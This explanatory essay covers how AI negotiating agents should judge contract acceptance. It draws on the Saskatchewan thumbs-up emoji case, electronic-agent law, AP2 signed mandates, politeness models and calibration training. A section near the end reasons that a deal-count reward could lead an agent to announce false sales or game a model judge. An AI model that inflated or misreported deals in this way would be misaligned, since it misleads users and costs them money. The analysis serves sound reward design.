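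In *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), Justice Keene of the Court of King's Bench for Saskatchewan found that Achter had accepted the contract by sending an emoji. He applied the objective test, under which a judge asks how each party's words and conduct would look to a reasonable person in the other party's position who knew the circumstances. What Achter privately meant by the emoji was therefore irrelevant. The circumstances included several earlier sales of durum wheat that the parties had arranged in the same way.

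| Date | Mickleborough's request | Achter's reply | Did Achter deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2020 | Confirm the durum contract | "Looks good" | Yes |
| 11 September 2020 | Confirm the durum contract | "Ok" | Yes |
| 21 October 2020 | Confirm the durum contract | "Yup" | Yes |
| 26 March 2021 | Confirm the flax contract | Thumbs-up | No |
| 10 June 2021 | Confirm the durum contract | "Ok" | Yes |

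"Looks good" is hardly firmer than the bicycle buyer's "Sounds great". It counted as an acceptance because Achter sent it when asked to confirm written terms, and he then delivered the wheat. Keene concluded that a reasonable bystander who knew this history would understand the thumbs-up the same way. The sale in June is weaker evidence than the others, since nobody reading the emoji in March could have known about it.

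Achter's best argument was that the earlier contracts were for grain he already had, whereas the flax contract committed him to deliver a crop he hadn't planted. A reasonable buyer would know that this was a bigger risk for the farmer. But Achter admitted that he had never told Mickleborough he wanted a different kind of contract. The photographed page was also headed "Deferred Delivery", the usual kind, in which the farmer owes a fixed quantity even if his crop fails. Over a later period of about 15 months, South West Terminal made 1,187 contracts of this kind and only 10 of the kind Achter had in mind.

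Keene also believed Mickleborough's account of the phone call, in which the two men had already made the deal aloud, so the thumbs-up only had to confirm it. If Keene had believed Achter's account instead, he would have had to rely on the earlier texts alone, and the result would have been less certain.

The damages were the difference between the contract price and the market price at the end of November. That came to $944.83 a tonne, or $82,200.21 for 87 tonnes, plus interest and costs. Achter had no flax to sell, so he had gained nothing from the higher price.

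### The appeal and the dissent

In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan upheld the decision by two votes to one, though all three judges agreed that the parties had made a contract. The majority accepted that a thumbs-up can be a mere acknowledgement, and wrote that Keene would have been wrong to treat it as always meaning "I agree". He had instead asked what this thumbs-up meant between these two men.

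The judges disagreed about whether Achter had signed anything. Under a Saskatchewan statute, courts can't enforce a contract for goods worth $50 or more unless the party being sued has signed a written note of it, or the buyer has received some of the goods or paid part of the price. The majority held that Achter had signed, because the emoji showed his agreement and the phone data sent with it identified him.

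Justice Barrington-Foote dissented. In his view, signing means adding one's name, or a mark that stands for it, to authenticate a document. He thought even a "yes" from a known phone number would not be a signature, so it did not matter that Achter had used an emoji. He argued that the signature rule exists partly to make people pay attention to what they are agreeing to, and that the majority's reading removed this protection for text messages.

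The dissent would have ruled for Achter only because Saskatchewan still has the signature rule. The majority listed British Columbia, Manitoba, New Brunswick and Ontario among the places that have abolished such rules, and a law reform body has proposed that Saskatchewan do the same. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025), which left the ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

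### Firmer words that did not bind

Achter's lawyers relied on an earlier Saskatchewan grain case, *Can-Am Farms v Parkland Pulse Grain* (2004), in which a buyer was waiting to hear back from a seller after a phone call. As the King's Bench judgment summarises it, the two had agreed on nothing, and the court held that the buyer should have contacted the seller to ask where things stood. The bicycle seller who hears "let me get back to you" is in much the same position, because she has no contract and can't create one by waiting.

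Even a detailed letter may not bind. In the American case *Empro v Ball-Co* (1989), Empro set out in a letter of intent how it would buy the assets of another manufacturer, Ball-Co, for $2.4 million. The letter made the purchase subject to a formal agreement and approval by Empro's shareholders and board. The talks stalled over Ball-Co's security for the part of the price to be paid later. Ball-Co began negotiating with someone else, and Empro sued. The federal appeals court also applied an objective test, but it found no contract because the letter left both sides free to withdraw.

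In the 1929 English case *May and Butcher v The King*, a government body confirmed the sale of surplus tents to a dealer, against a deposit of £1,000, but the parties left the prices to be agreed later. The House of Lords held that they had no contract because an essential term was missing. In the flax appeal, the dissenting judge quoted the case for the rule that a contract must settle everything that needs settling. He found that the flax contract did, since it specified the parties, the goods, the price and the delivery month.

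Tone doesn't explain these results. Achter's reply was extremely brief, while the letter of intent ran to several pages. The factual differences between the cases are easier to see when compared with the bicycle sale.

| | Flax contract | Ball-Co letter | Bicycle buyer's first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was on the table | Written terms and a request to confirm them | Terms for a later formal agreement | An offer at $1,000 |
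| What was still open | Nothing essential | Security for the unpaid price | Whether she wants it |
| Whose approval was still to come | Nobody's, as far as the buyer knew | Shareholders and board | Her partner's |
| Result | Contract | No contract | Almost certainly no contract |

If the seller's agent later writes, "Please confirm that you'll buy the bicycle for $1,000 and collect it on Saturday", and the buyer replies with a thumbs-up, she has probably now agreed to buy it.

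### How an agent could apply the objective test

The objective test suits an agent in one respect, because it depends on messages and conduct that the agent can see. But the agent also needs the history of the parties' dealings. An agent working for South West Terminal that saw only the last two messages would have had little reason to read the reply as "accepted" rather than "received". If it also had the three exchanges from 2020 and a note of the phone call, it should have recorded an acceptance.

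An agent following a cautious rule that an emoji never counts as a yes would have missed the agreement. It might then have bought another 87 tonnes of flax elsewhere, leaving the company with twice what it wanted if Achter had delivered. The agent therefore has to learn how each counterparty usually says yes, and can't use one farmer's habits to interpret another's replies.

The legal answer is also of limited practical use. Achter had legally accepted the contract but still did not deliver, and his last attempt to appeal did not fail until July 2025. A company may pursue a debtor that long for $82,000, but few people would do so for a small sale such as a bicycle.

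### When software writes the reply

If a user's agent accepts a contract with a thumbs-up, the user normally can't avoid the contract by pointing out that software sent it. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. It allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms, and it allows an agent to form a contract with a person. The Act treats an electronic message as a person's if it was that person's act, and the official commentary includes acts of the person's electronic agent, which it describes as a tool. The drafters had simpler programs in mind, but noted that courts might one day have to apply the definition of "electronic agent" to software that acts autonomously.

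Under the Act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's agent can usually cancel its effect if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly and give back anything received. A confirmation step therefore protects the seller as well as the buyer. Without one, a bicycle buyer who accidentally taps "accept" may be able to undo the purchase.

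*UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025) contains a newer set of rules, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024 and later published with a guide. The rules have no force until a country enacts them. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is responsible for sending an automated message. If they haven't, the message counts as the act of the person who used the system to send it, even if its content was unexpected. To identify that person, a court may look at who deployed, controlled and benefited from the system.

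According to the guide, anyone who uses an automated system in trade generally bears the risk of what it produces. Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes an exception. The other side can't rely on an automated message if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If an agent accidentally offers a $1,000 bicycle for $10, a buyer should probably realize that the user didn't expect that price. But if the agent replies "Looks good" to a fair offer, the other side has no reason to suspect an error, so the exception would rarely help a user whose agent was merely being polite.

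Neither set of rules settles what an agent "knew" or "intended" when it read a message. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance, such as looking at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but left the matter to judges. It is also unclear how courts will apply the reasonable-person standard when both sides are language models, which may share phrasings that a human reader would misunderstand.

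### Who bears the loss?

The user bears the loss in each of the following situations, but for different reasons. The prices are invented. The outcomes follow from ordinary contract principles, whose details vary between countries.

Suppose first that the seller's agent treats one buyer's "Sounds great, let me get back to you" as a sale and rejects a second buyer's offer of $950. The first buyer then decides against the bicycle. Neither buyer owes anything, because the first never agreed and rejecting the second's offer ended it. The second buyer may also have bought another bicycle by now. If the seller eventually gets $850, the mistake has cost her $100.

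The loss can be larger if the user is a dealer who resells the goods. Say the dealer's agent offers $1,000 for a bicycle, the owner replies that it sounds great and she'll get back to him, and the agent reports a purchase. The dealer promises the bicycle to a customer for $1,200. The owner then decides to keep it, as she is entitled to do. The dealer is still bound by his contract with the customer, so he must either buy a similar bicycle, perhaps for $1,500, and lose $300, or pay the customer about the same amount in damages. His loss depends on how far the market price has moved. If South West Terminal had promised Achter's flax to a customer at the price it expected to pay, and the court had found no contract with Achter, it would have had to bear the $82,200 itself.

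An agent can also commit its user by accident, which makes a model that is polite by default risky here. Suppose a seller writes, "Please confirm the bicycle at $1,000, collection on Saturday." The buyer's agent answers "Looks good, thanks!" as a courtesy and then asks its user, who doesn't want the bicycle. By the reasoning in the flax case, she may already have bought it. If the seller then has to sell it to someone else for $800, he could claim the $200 difference from her. She may have told her agent never to buy without asking, but the seller had no way of knowing that.

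This last loss is the easiest to prevent because the user's own agent writes the message that causes it. The agent can reply, "Thank you, I've received this and will ask her. This is not an acceptance." This is a little stiff, but a reasonable reader could not mistake it for a yes. In the other two situations, the agent has to wait for a clear acceptance before it turns buyers away or lets its user resell anything.

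The user might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, and the supplier's terms of service may limit them.

### Signed mandates

Another approach is to define in advance what counts as acceptance, so that no agent has to infer it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for purchases that AI agents make. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, the project's overview, lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among the protocol's principles. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, so that it doesn't depend on any one company's platform. According to the overview, two FIDO working groups are continuing to standardise it.

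The specification stood at version 0.2 in June 2026. As *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes it, the protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. When the user is present, a purchase goes through these steps:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout, a file that fixes what the user would be buying and on what terms.
2. The agent prepares two mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the checkout.
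3. The user sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that conventional software controls instead of a language model, and signs both mandates there.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details. That company checks the mandate and releases what the agent needs to pay.
5. The agent gives the shop the mandate for the goods. The shop's software checks that it matches the original checkout, then returns a receipt that accepts or rejects it. The payment processor issues a second receipt.

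Version 0.2 added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. The user signs limits beforehand, for example a bicycle of a certain size for no more than $1,000. The agent chooses a bicycle and signs the specific purchase with its own digital key, and the shop checks the purchase against the limits. The permission should expire as soon as practical. The agent may not present another permission until it has received a rejection for the last one, so that it doesn't buy two bicycles when the user wanted one.

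Conventional software must carry out all these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the shop's communication. A model can tell its user "Deal confirmed!", but the receipt shows whether the shop has accepted. This would help with all three losses. A dealer can wait for the receipt before he resells the bicycle, a shop can keep it on sale until a valid mandate arrives, and a stray "Looks good" can't trigger a payment. If the parties later disagree, the mandates and receipts show what each saw and approved, whereas the two men in the flax case had to argue about this from memory.

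### What a mandate leaves unprotected

AP2 controls payment, but a contract can exist before anybody pays. If two agents settle a price in ordinary messages, a court might find an agreement there even though nobody has signed a mandate. South West Terminal's form had a space for the farmer's signature, but the parties had stopped using it, and Achter was bound even though he left it blank. To avoid this, the parties would have to agree at the outset that nothing binds them until both complete the formal step, and then keep to that agreement. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though their May draft is not yet an official position of the European Law Institute.

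Bargaining before the checkout is also outside the protocol. Suppose a shop's agent says it will "see what it can do" about a price of $900, and the buyer's agent reports that the shop has agreed. The signed checkout will show $1,000, so the user will discover the mistake before she pays, much as the attached terms exposed the missing ball in the hats game in PRESENT. By then she may have let a better offer elsewhere expire.

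A mandate can also record the wrong intention, because the agent writes it from its own understanding of what the user wants. If she asked for a bicycle for her daughter and the agent chose an adult's frame, the signature proves only that she approved what was on the screen. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved unsafe requests, which suggests that some users will sign without noticing such a mistake.

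Other payment standards now under development address the same side of the transaction. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the companies involved in a payment access information about what the consumer had authorised. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, also argues for verifiable human authorisation in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Proof that the user said yes would help most with the third loss, in which an agent commits its user by accident. It would do little for a seller whose agent has misread a buyer's email.

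### People who follow no protocol

The bicycle buyer is a private person answering a marketplace message and has probably never heard of a mandate. She will write "sounds great" or telephone. The seller's agent can still ask her for one defined act, such as replying "YES, $1,000" or paying a $50 deposit through a link. The Saskatchewan signature rule, which descends from an English statute of 1677, makes an exception for a buyer who gives "something in earnest to bind the contract", such as a deposit. Because a deposit costs the buyer money, it is better evidence than any wording that she means to come back. But it can't replace missing terms, as the tent dealer found after putting down £1,000 without agreeing on a price.

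The buyer may ignore the link and write "Yes of course, see you Saturday!" She has plainly accepted, and an agent that counts only the prescribed word will miss the sale. If she answers "Perfect, will do soon", the agent must again interpret a polite reply and decide whether to ask again. That decision depends on how likely she is to buy and how serious a mistake would be.

Phone calls leave even less evidence, unless somebody records them. After a call, the agent can send a short message stating the item, price and date, and ask the buyer to confirm. Mickleborough did this with the flax, and his company won the case because of it. He could have avoided the case by asking Achter to reply "I agree to sell 87 tonnes at $17 a bushel", since a farmer who only wanted to acknowledge the message would have had to say so.

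## Estimating whether the other side will commit, and training models to do it

If a buyer answers a request for confirmation with another vague reply, the agent still has to decide what to do. To choose well, it needs to estimate how likely the buyer is to pay the $1,000 and roughly how much each mistake would hurt the seller.

The agent should keep its estimate of whether the other side will commit separate from its record of what the parties have agreed. Even if 95% of the buyers who write "Sounds great, let me get back to you" eventually pay, an agent that marks the item as sold when it gets that message is recording an agreement the buyer hasn't made.

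### A one-in-three chance and a $900 offer

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that half of the people who reply to the bicycle listing go on to buy at $1,000. Of those who will buy, 30% first send a reply like "Sounds great, let me get back to you". Of those who won't, 60% do. Out of 1,000 people, 150 future buyers and 300 others would therefore send it, so a person who sends it has a one-in-three chance of buying. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

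P(buys | reply) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3

The result also depends on the starting figure. If 80% of the people who replied bought the bicycle, perhaps because they had all tried it first, the same words would leave a two-in-three chance of a sale.

Suppose a second buyer makes a firm offer of $900 that expires tonight. If the seller turns it down and the first buyer doesn't come back, she expects to get $700 later. Waiting is therefore worth 1/3 × $1,000 + 2/3 × $700 = $800 on average, so she should take the $900. Waiting would be better only if the first buyer's chance of buying were above two-thirds.

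An agent that mistakes the reply for a sale turns down the $900 offer, which costs the seller $100 on average. The first buyer still pays one time in three, and in those cases the mistake looks like good judgement.

The agent can also ask the first buyer for a firm answer today. Suppose this reveals whether the buyer will buy but drives off 10% of the people who would have bought. The seller then has a 30% chance of getting $1,000 and otherwise takes the $900, so asking is worth $930 on average.

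| Chance that the first buyer would pay | Wait | Take the $900 | Ask for an answer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $730 | $900 | $909 |
| 33% | $800 | $900 | $930 |
| 67% | $900 | $900 | $960 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $900 | $990 |

Asking is the best choice until the chance that the first buyer will commit reaches about 95%. An agent that knew whether the first buyer would commit would earn the seller $933 on average, only $3 more than asking does. So where a quick question is possible, better interpretation adds very little.

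Asking works well here because the $900 offer stays open while the agent waits for an answer. The agent also has to take that offer if no answer arrives by the deadline. Without a second buyer, asking would be worth $790 and waiting $800, because asking would risk annoying the first buyer on a day when the seller had nothing to decide. The 10% is a guess, but a marketplace could measure the real figure by sending the question to a random half of its undecided buyers.

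### Working backwards from a polite remark

The example assumes that the agent knows how often each kind of buyer sends the reply. It could estimate this by counting past cases, or from a theory of why people write such replies. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a polite speaker as someone who weighs several aims when choosing words. In its main example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann's true opinion, *s*, is between zero and three hearts, and she must choose her words, *w*.

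The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. This listener gives each possible opinion a probability in proportion to how well the words fit it and how likely it was beforehand (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P₀(s | w) ∝ fit(w, s) × P(s)

A simple polite speaker scores each possible remark by its effect on that listener:

U(w; s, φ) = φ × ln P₀(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E₀[V(s) | w] − C(w)

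The first term rewards informing, and is highest when the literal listener would guess Ann's true opinion. The second rewards kindness. V(s) is how much Bob would like a given rating, and E₀ is the average over the ratings he would infer, so "amazing" scores well however bad the poem was. The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about kindness, to 1, for one who cares only about informing. C(w) is a small cost for longer remarks. The speaker usually picks a high-scoring remark, and α sets how reliably:

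P₁(w | s, φ) ∝ exp(α × U(w; s, φ))

A listener who knows that people talk this way can reverse the calculation, estimating Ann's opinion and her concern for kindness together:

P(s, φ | w) ∝ P₁(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

If Ann says "amazing", Bob can't be sure whether the poem was good or she was being kind. If she says "terrible", the poem probably was, because kindness can't explain that answer.

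The same reasoning can produce the figures in the bicycle example. Suppose half of the people who reply are blunt and half are tactful, and both groups are equally likely to buy. People who will buy send the deferral 30% of the time in both groups, because they really do have a partner to ask. Among those who won't buy, blunt people usually say no, while tactful people nearly always defer.

| | Blunt | Tactful | Both together |
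|---|---|---|---|
| Will buy, and sends the deferral | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Won't buy, and sends the deferral | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of buying after the deferral | 50% | 25% | 33% |

The reply halves the chance of a sale if the buyer is tactful, but doesn't change it if the buyer is blunt. It also raises the probability that the buyer is tactful from 50% to 67%. If an agent has already seen this buyer turn down another item with a plain "no thanks", the buyer is probably blunter than that figure suggests, so the agent should raise its estimate of the chance of a sale towards 50%.

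### How well the model fits

The full 2020 model has a third aim, because speakers also care how they come across. Its speaker thinks about a listener who works backwards, and scores a remark as follows:

U = ω₁ × ln P(s | w) + ω₂ × E[V(s) | w] + ω₃ × ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

The three weights are for informing, being kind, and appearing to balance honesty and kindness in a particular way. A speaker who can't be both truthful and kind about a bad poem can at least show that she cares about both, for example by saying that it "wasn't terrible".

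Yoon and colleagues tested this on 202 people in the United States. Each person read 12 scenarios, one for each combination of four true opinions and three goals (to be informative, to be kind, or both). They completed Ann's answer by choosing "was" or "wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". As the researchers had predicted, when told to be both informative and kind about a bad performance, people often chose a negated phrase such as "wasn't terrible".

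The model accounted for 97% of the variation in these choices (r² = 0.97). That is weak evidence for the full model, because a version without the kindness term reached 0.96 and one without self-presentation reached 0.92. Yoon and colleagues point out that people almost never chose certain phrases, which makes high correlations easy to get. A stricter comparison, which penalises a model for being flexible enough to fit anything, favoured the full version over the next best by more than 50,000 to one. The researchers registered the test in advance, but they estimated the weights from the same answers they used to test the model. The result therefore shows that the model describes these choices well, but not that the same weights would predict choices in another setting.

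That experiment tested speakers, but a negotiating agent is usually the listener. *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) tested listeners, using an earlier model with no self-presentation term. The researchers told 35 people what Bob had said about Ann's cake and whether he wanted to be honest, nice or mean, then asked them what he really thought of it. When Bob wanted to be nice, people discounted his praise, and they discounted "amazing" more than "okay". They took a nice speaker's "bad" at face value. The model explained 91% of the variation in the average answers, and 97% without the speakers who wanted to be mean, whose praise people heard as sarcasm.

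In another experiment, 45 people learned what Bob really thought and had to infer his goal. The model again fitted their answers well (r² = 0.82). The bicycle seller has a harder task than either group because she knows neither what the buyer has decided nor how tactful the buyer is, and the experiments tested those two inferences separately.

In a sale, people may also be vague out of self-interest. A buyer who promises to get back to the seller keeps the $1,000 offer open while looking for a cheaper bicycle. The model assumes that speaker and listener have no such conflict of interest, and Yoon and colleagues accept that where they do, the wish for deniability probably matters more. Some buyers may also write "let me get back to you" because people usually do. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* presents a later model that adds such community expectations to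 the speaker's own aims. An agent that used the 2020 model unchanged would probably attribute too much of a buyer's vagueness to politeness.

### Scoring the estimates

If an agent estimates a 90% chance of a sale when the real chance is one in three, a single failed sale can't prove it wrong, since a 90% chance fails one time in ten. Over many sales, we can check whether the agent is calibrated by seeing whether about 90% of the buyers to whom it gave a 90% chance paid.

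Calibration isn't enough on its own. If half the people who reply buy the bicycle, an agent that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user tell who will buy. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a sale counts as 1, no sale counts as 0, and lower scores are better.

In the example, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the buyer pays and 0.81 if not, for an expected score of 1/3 × 0.01 + 2/3 × 0.81 = 0.54. A forecast of 1/3 has an expected score of 0.22. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

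(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is zero when the forecast equals the true probability, so the agent does best by stating what it really expects. The second part, 0.22 here, comes from the buyer's unpredictability, and no forecaster who has only this reply can avoid it.

The Brier score doesn't measure what an error costs the seller. If the true chance of commitment is one in three, an agent that estimates 60% would still take the $900. One that estimates 70% would wait and lose her $100 on average, even though its Brier score is only slightly worse.

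Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, scored language models in this way on eight collections of real conversations. They cut each conversation off partway through and asked the model for the probability of an outcome, such as two people reaching a deal or someone donating to charity. GPT-4's Brier score was 3.8% better than the score from always forecasting the average outcome, and 8.5% better after the researchers corrected its forecasts using about 250 conversations with known results.

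This sounds small, but a short stretch of conversation may not reveal much. In the bicycle example, an agent that knew the right probabilities and saw only whether each person had sent the deferral would improve on a constant forecast by 9%. Sicilia and colleagues had no human forecasts for comparison, so their results don't show how much better GPT-4 could have done.

The correction needs no retraining. It raises the odds to a power and then multiplies them by a constant, both chosen to fit past results. Suppose an agent estimates a 90% chance of payment, or odds of 9 to 1, in cases where the buyer pays a third of the time. Taking the square root gives 3 to 1, and dividing by six gives 1 to 2, or a one in three chance. A marketplace with a few hundred finished sales could fit this correction to its own agents, though it would have to check that the fit still held when buyers or models changed.

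Sicilia and colleagues found that GPT-4 underestimated the chance of unpleasant outcomes by about 11 percentage points, while its average error across all outcomes was close to one point. The unpleasant outcomes included refusals to donate, personal attacks and unhappy negotiators. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences had made the model reluctant to predict things people dislike. This bias would be especially harmful to a seller, whose agent would expect too many deferrals to end in a sale. However, the 11-point figure combines refusals with other unpleasant outcomes, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

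In both the bicycle example and this study, the agent has to guess the buyer's decision. But the buyer may not have decided yet, and her own estimate of whether she'll buy would be useful to the seller. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (2024) studies a related problem, in which a model has to predict how uncertain other people are.

### Training a model to admit doubt

The usual way to train a model to reason gives it 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence, *q*, alongside each answer, and subtracted a Brier score from the reward:

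reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right (*q* = *p*), and among answers with honest confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the model has to predict whether the bicycle buyer will pay, and the chance of payment is one-third. Under the usual reward, "no" averages two-thirds whatever the model's stated confidence. Under the new reward, "no" averages 0.44 with the accurate confidence of two-thirds and 0.33 with a confidence of 100%. "Yes" averages 0.11 with the accurate confidence of one-third and −0.21 with a confidence of 90%.

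Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier part, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence in it and get a perfect score.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Confidence gap, same kind | Accuracy, six other tests | Confidence gap, six other tests |
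|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the gap left by ordinary training, to 21 points. That is still a lot for a seller, because an error of that size would make an even chance of a sale look like 71%, enough to make an agent turn down the $900 and wait.

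Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty helped much less, reducing the gap on familiar questions from 37 points to 34. Prompting an agent to be careful about vague replies may therefore do little to make its confidence more accurate, though the study did not test vague replies.

Researchers have since tried other rewards. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier score with a reward based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model's uncertainty is spread, and tests it on general-knowledge questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. Researchers can look up the answers to general-knowledge questions, but to train an agent on deferrals in the same way, they would need to know how each one turned out.

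### Where the right answers would come from

Sales records are the most obvious source of training data, since they show whether a buyer who deferred later paid. Sicilia and colleagues used recorded outcomes similarly, and their fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models beat a model ten times larger by up to 11% on conversations like those in their training data.

Unlike finished research conversations, real sales records are missing some outcomes. If the seller takes the $900, nobody learns whether the first buyer would have paid. The recorded outcomes would then come mostly from buyers whom sellers thought worth waiting for, and an agent trained on them would overestimate how many deferrals end in a sale. To correct this, a marketplace could have sellers wait for a random sample of buyers and compensate those who lose a second offer by waiting.

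The agent's own behaviour also affects the records. A buyer who leaves after three reminders is recorded as someone who didn't want the bicycle. Asking for a firm answer provides a label the same day, but by assumption it drives off some willing buyers, so those labels would understate the remaining chance.

Human readers could label whether a reply like "Sounds great, let me get back to you" commits the buyer, and nearly all would say that it doesn't, but they can't see whether the buyer later paid. An agent needs training on both commitment and payment so that it can decide what to record and whether to wait. The training that more than doubled a small model's score on Persian ritual politeness used labels for whether a reply was appropriate, which wouldn't directly teach an agent to make either decision.

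### How a reward for closing deals could go wrong

For a company that sells negotiating agents, an obvious measure of success is the number of deals they close. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for announcing a sale that goes through and 0 for anything else. After the bicycle buyer's deferral, announcing a sale scores a third of a point on average, while reporting "undecided" scores 0. Training would therefore push the agent to announce a sale every time, just as the right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing.

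A penalty for false announcements would fix this if it were large enough. If the agent loses *c* points for a false one, it should announce a sale only when the probability of a sale is above c / (1 + c). With a penalty of two points, the threshold is two-thirds. The same threshold applies to the seller's choice between waiting and taking the $900, because waiting gains her $100 if the first buyer pays and loses her $200 if not. A reward equal to the money the seller receives would include the right penalty automatically.

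The danger is greater if the reward depends on what somebody says instead of what happens. If the agent's own report counts as proof of a sale, a false report earns the same reward as a real sale. If a model judge grades the conversation, the agent may learn to draw buyers into friendly remarks that the judge misclassifies as consent. Even a reward based on real payments could discourage the agent from asking for confirmation if the reward also favoured speed.

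These predictions come from the arithmetic, and no published experiment appears to have tested them by rewarding an agent for closing deals and then counting the false deals it announced. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that the better kind of reward can work for bargaining. Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on economic results that software could check, and it won more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. If software also registers each acceptance, such an agent can't earn reward by announcing a false deal, but it gets no practice at recognising a real deal in ordinary conversation.

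### Knowing what the other side wants and acting on it

Recent work on inferring what a counterparty has in mind mostly concerns prices and preferences, not whether the counterparty is ready to commit. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), for example, guides a buyer's agent to estimate the seller's hidden cost from earlier moves before deciding how much to offer. This work can still show whether an agent that understands the other side better also acts better.

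*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) gives the most direct evidence. Cui and Lin used recorded conversations in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three, so there are six possible rankings. They built a system in which a language model scores how well the conversation fits each ranking, Bayes' rule turns the scores into probabilities, and a simple program uses these to choose a move. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the whole system and write out its probabilities before each move.

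| System | Brier score for the other camper's ranking |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian system | 0.085 |
| The model trained to imitate it | 0.114 |
| Giving all six rankings equal probability | 0.139 |
| A prompted model with 70 billion parameters | 0.194 |

Cui and Lin divide their scores by the number of rankings, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.22 for the bicycle. The large prompted model did worse than an agent that ignored the conversation, partly because the researchers estimated its probabilities from only five sampled answers, which makes them very coarse.

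They also tried scoring each message separately and multiplying the results, as the agent in the bicycle example would if it treated every new message as fresh evidence. This did worse than assigning equal probabilities at every setting they tried. Signs in a conversation often appear together, and an agent that counts them separately exaggerates what they show. If a compliment and a deferral each seem to halve the odds of a sale but nearly always appear in the same message, counting the second as well as the first would cut the chance from one in three to one in five, even though the second adds almost no information.

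The imitating model had learned to state reasonable beliefs, so Cui and Lin checked whether it used them. They replaced its stated probabilities with 100% on the correct ranking and let it continue. Its move changed on 1.5% of turns, compared with 1.8% when they inserted a wrong ranking. The model seems to have learned to state beliefs and to choose moves as two separate skills. An agent could likewise tell its user that the bicycle buyer has a one-in-three chance of paying and still turn down the second buyer.

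In the original system, the probabilities feed directly into the program that chooses the move, so this can't happen. But better beliefs didn't make that system's decisions more like those of the human campers. A version that always gave the six rankings equal probability matched their decisions about accepting offers slightly better. The campers may not have made good decisions. Also, a camper who is offered a deal can accept it largely based on how many points it gives them, while the bicycle seller's choice depends much more on what the buyer will do.

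In the Salesforce experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale. The agents had accurate models of the other side but benefited little from them. The researchers gave some agents a ranked summary of the other side's preferences in their instructions, so those agents didn't have to work them out. Agents without the summary inferred some preferences from the conversation with better-than-chance accuracy.

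When only the seller had the summary, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is an agent's ideal deal, the buyer's average rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, though the seller's drop could be due to chance. These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's gain disappears and the seller does clearly worse, falling from about 0.39 to 0.31.

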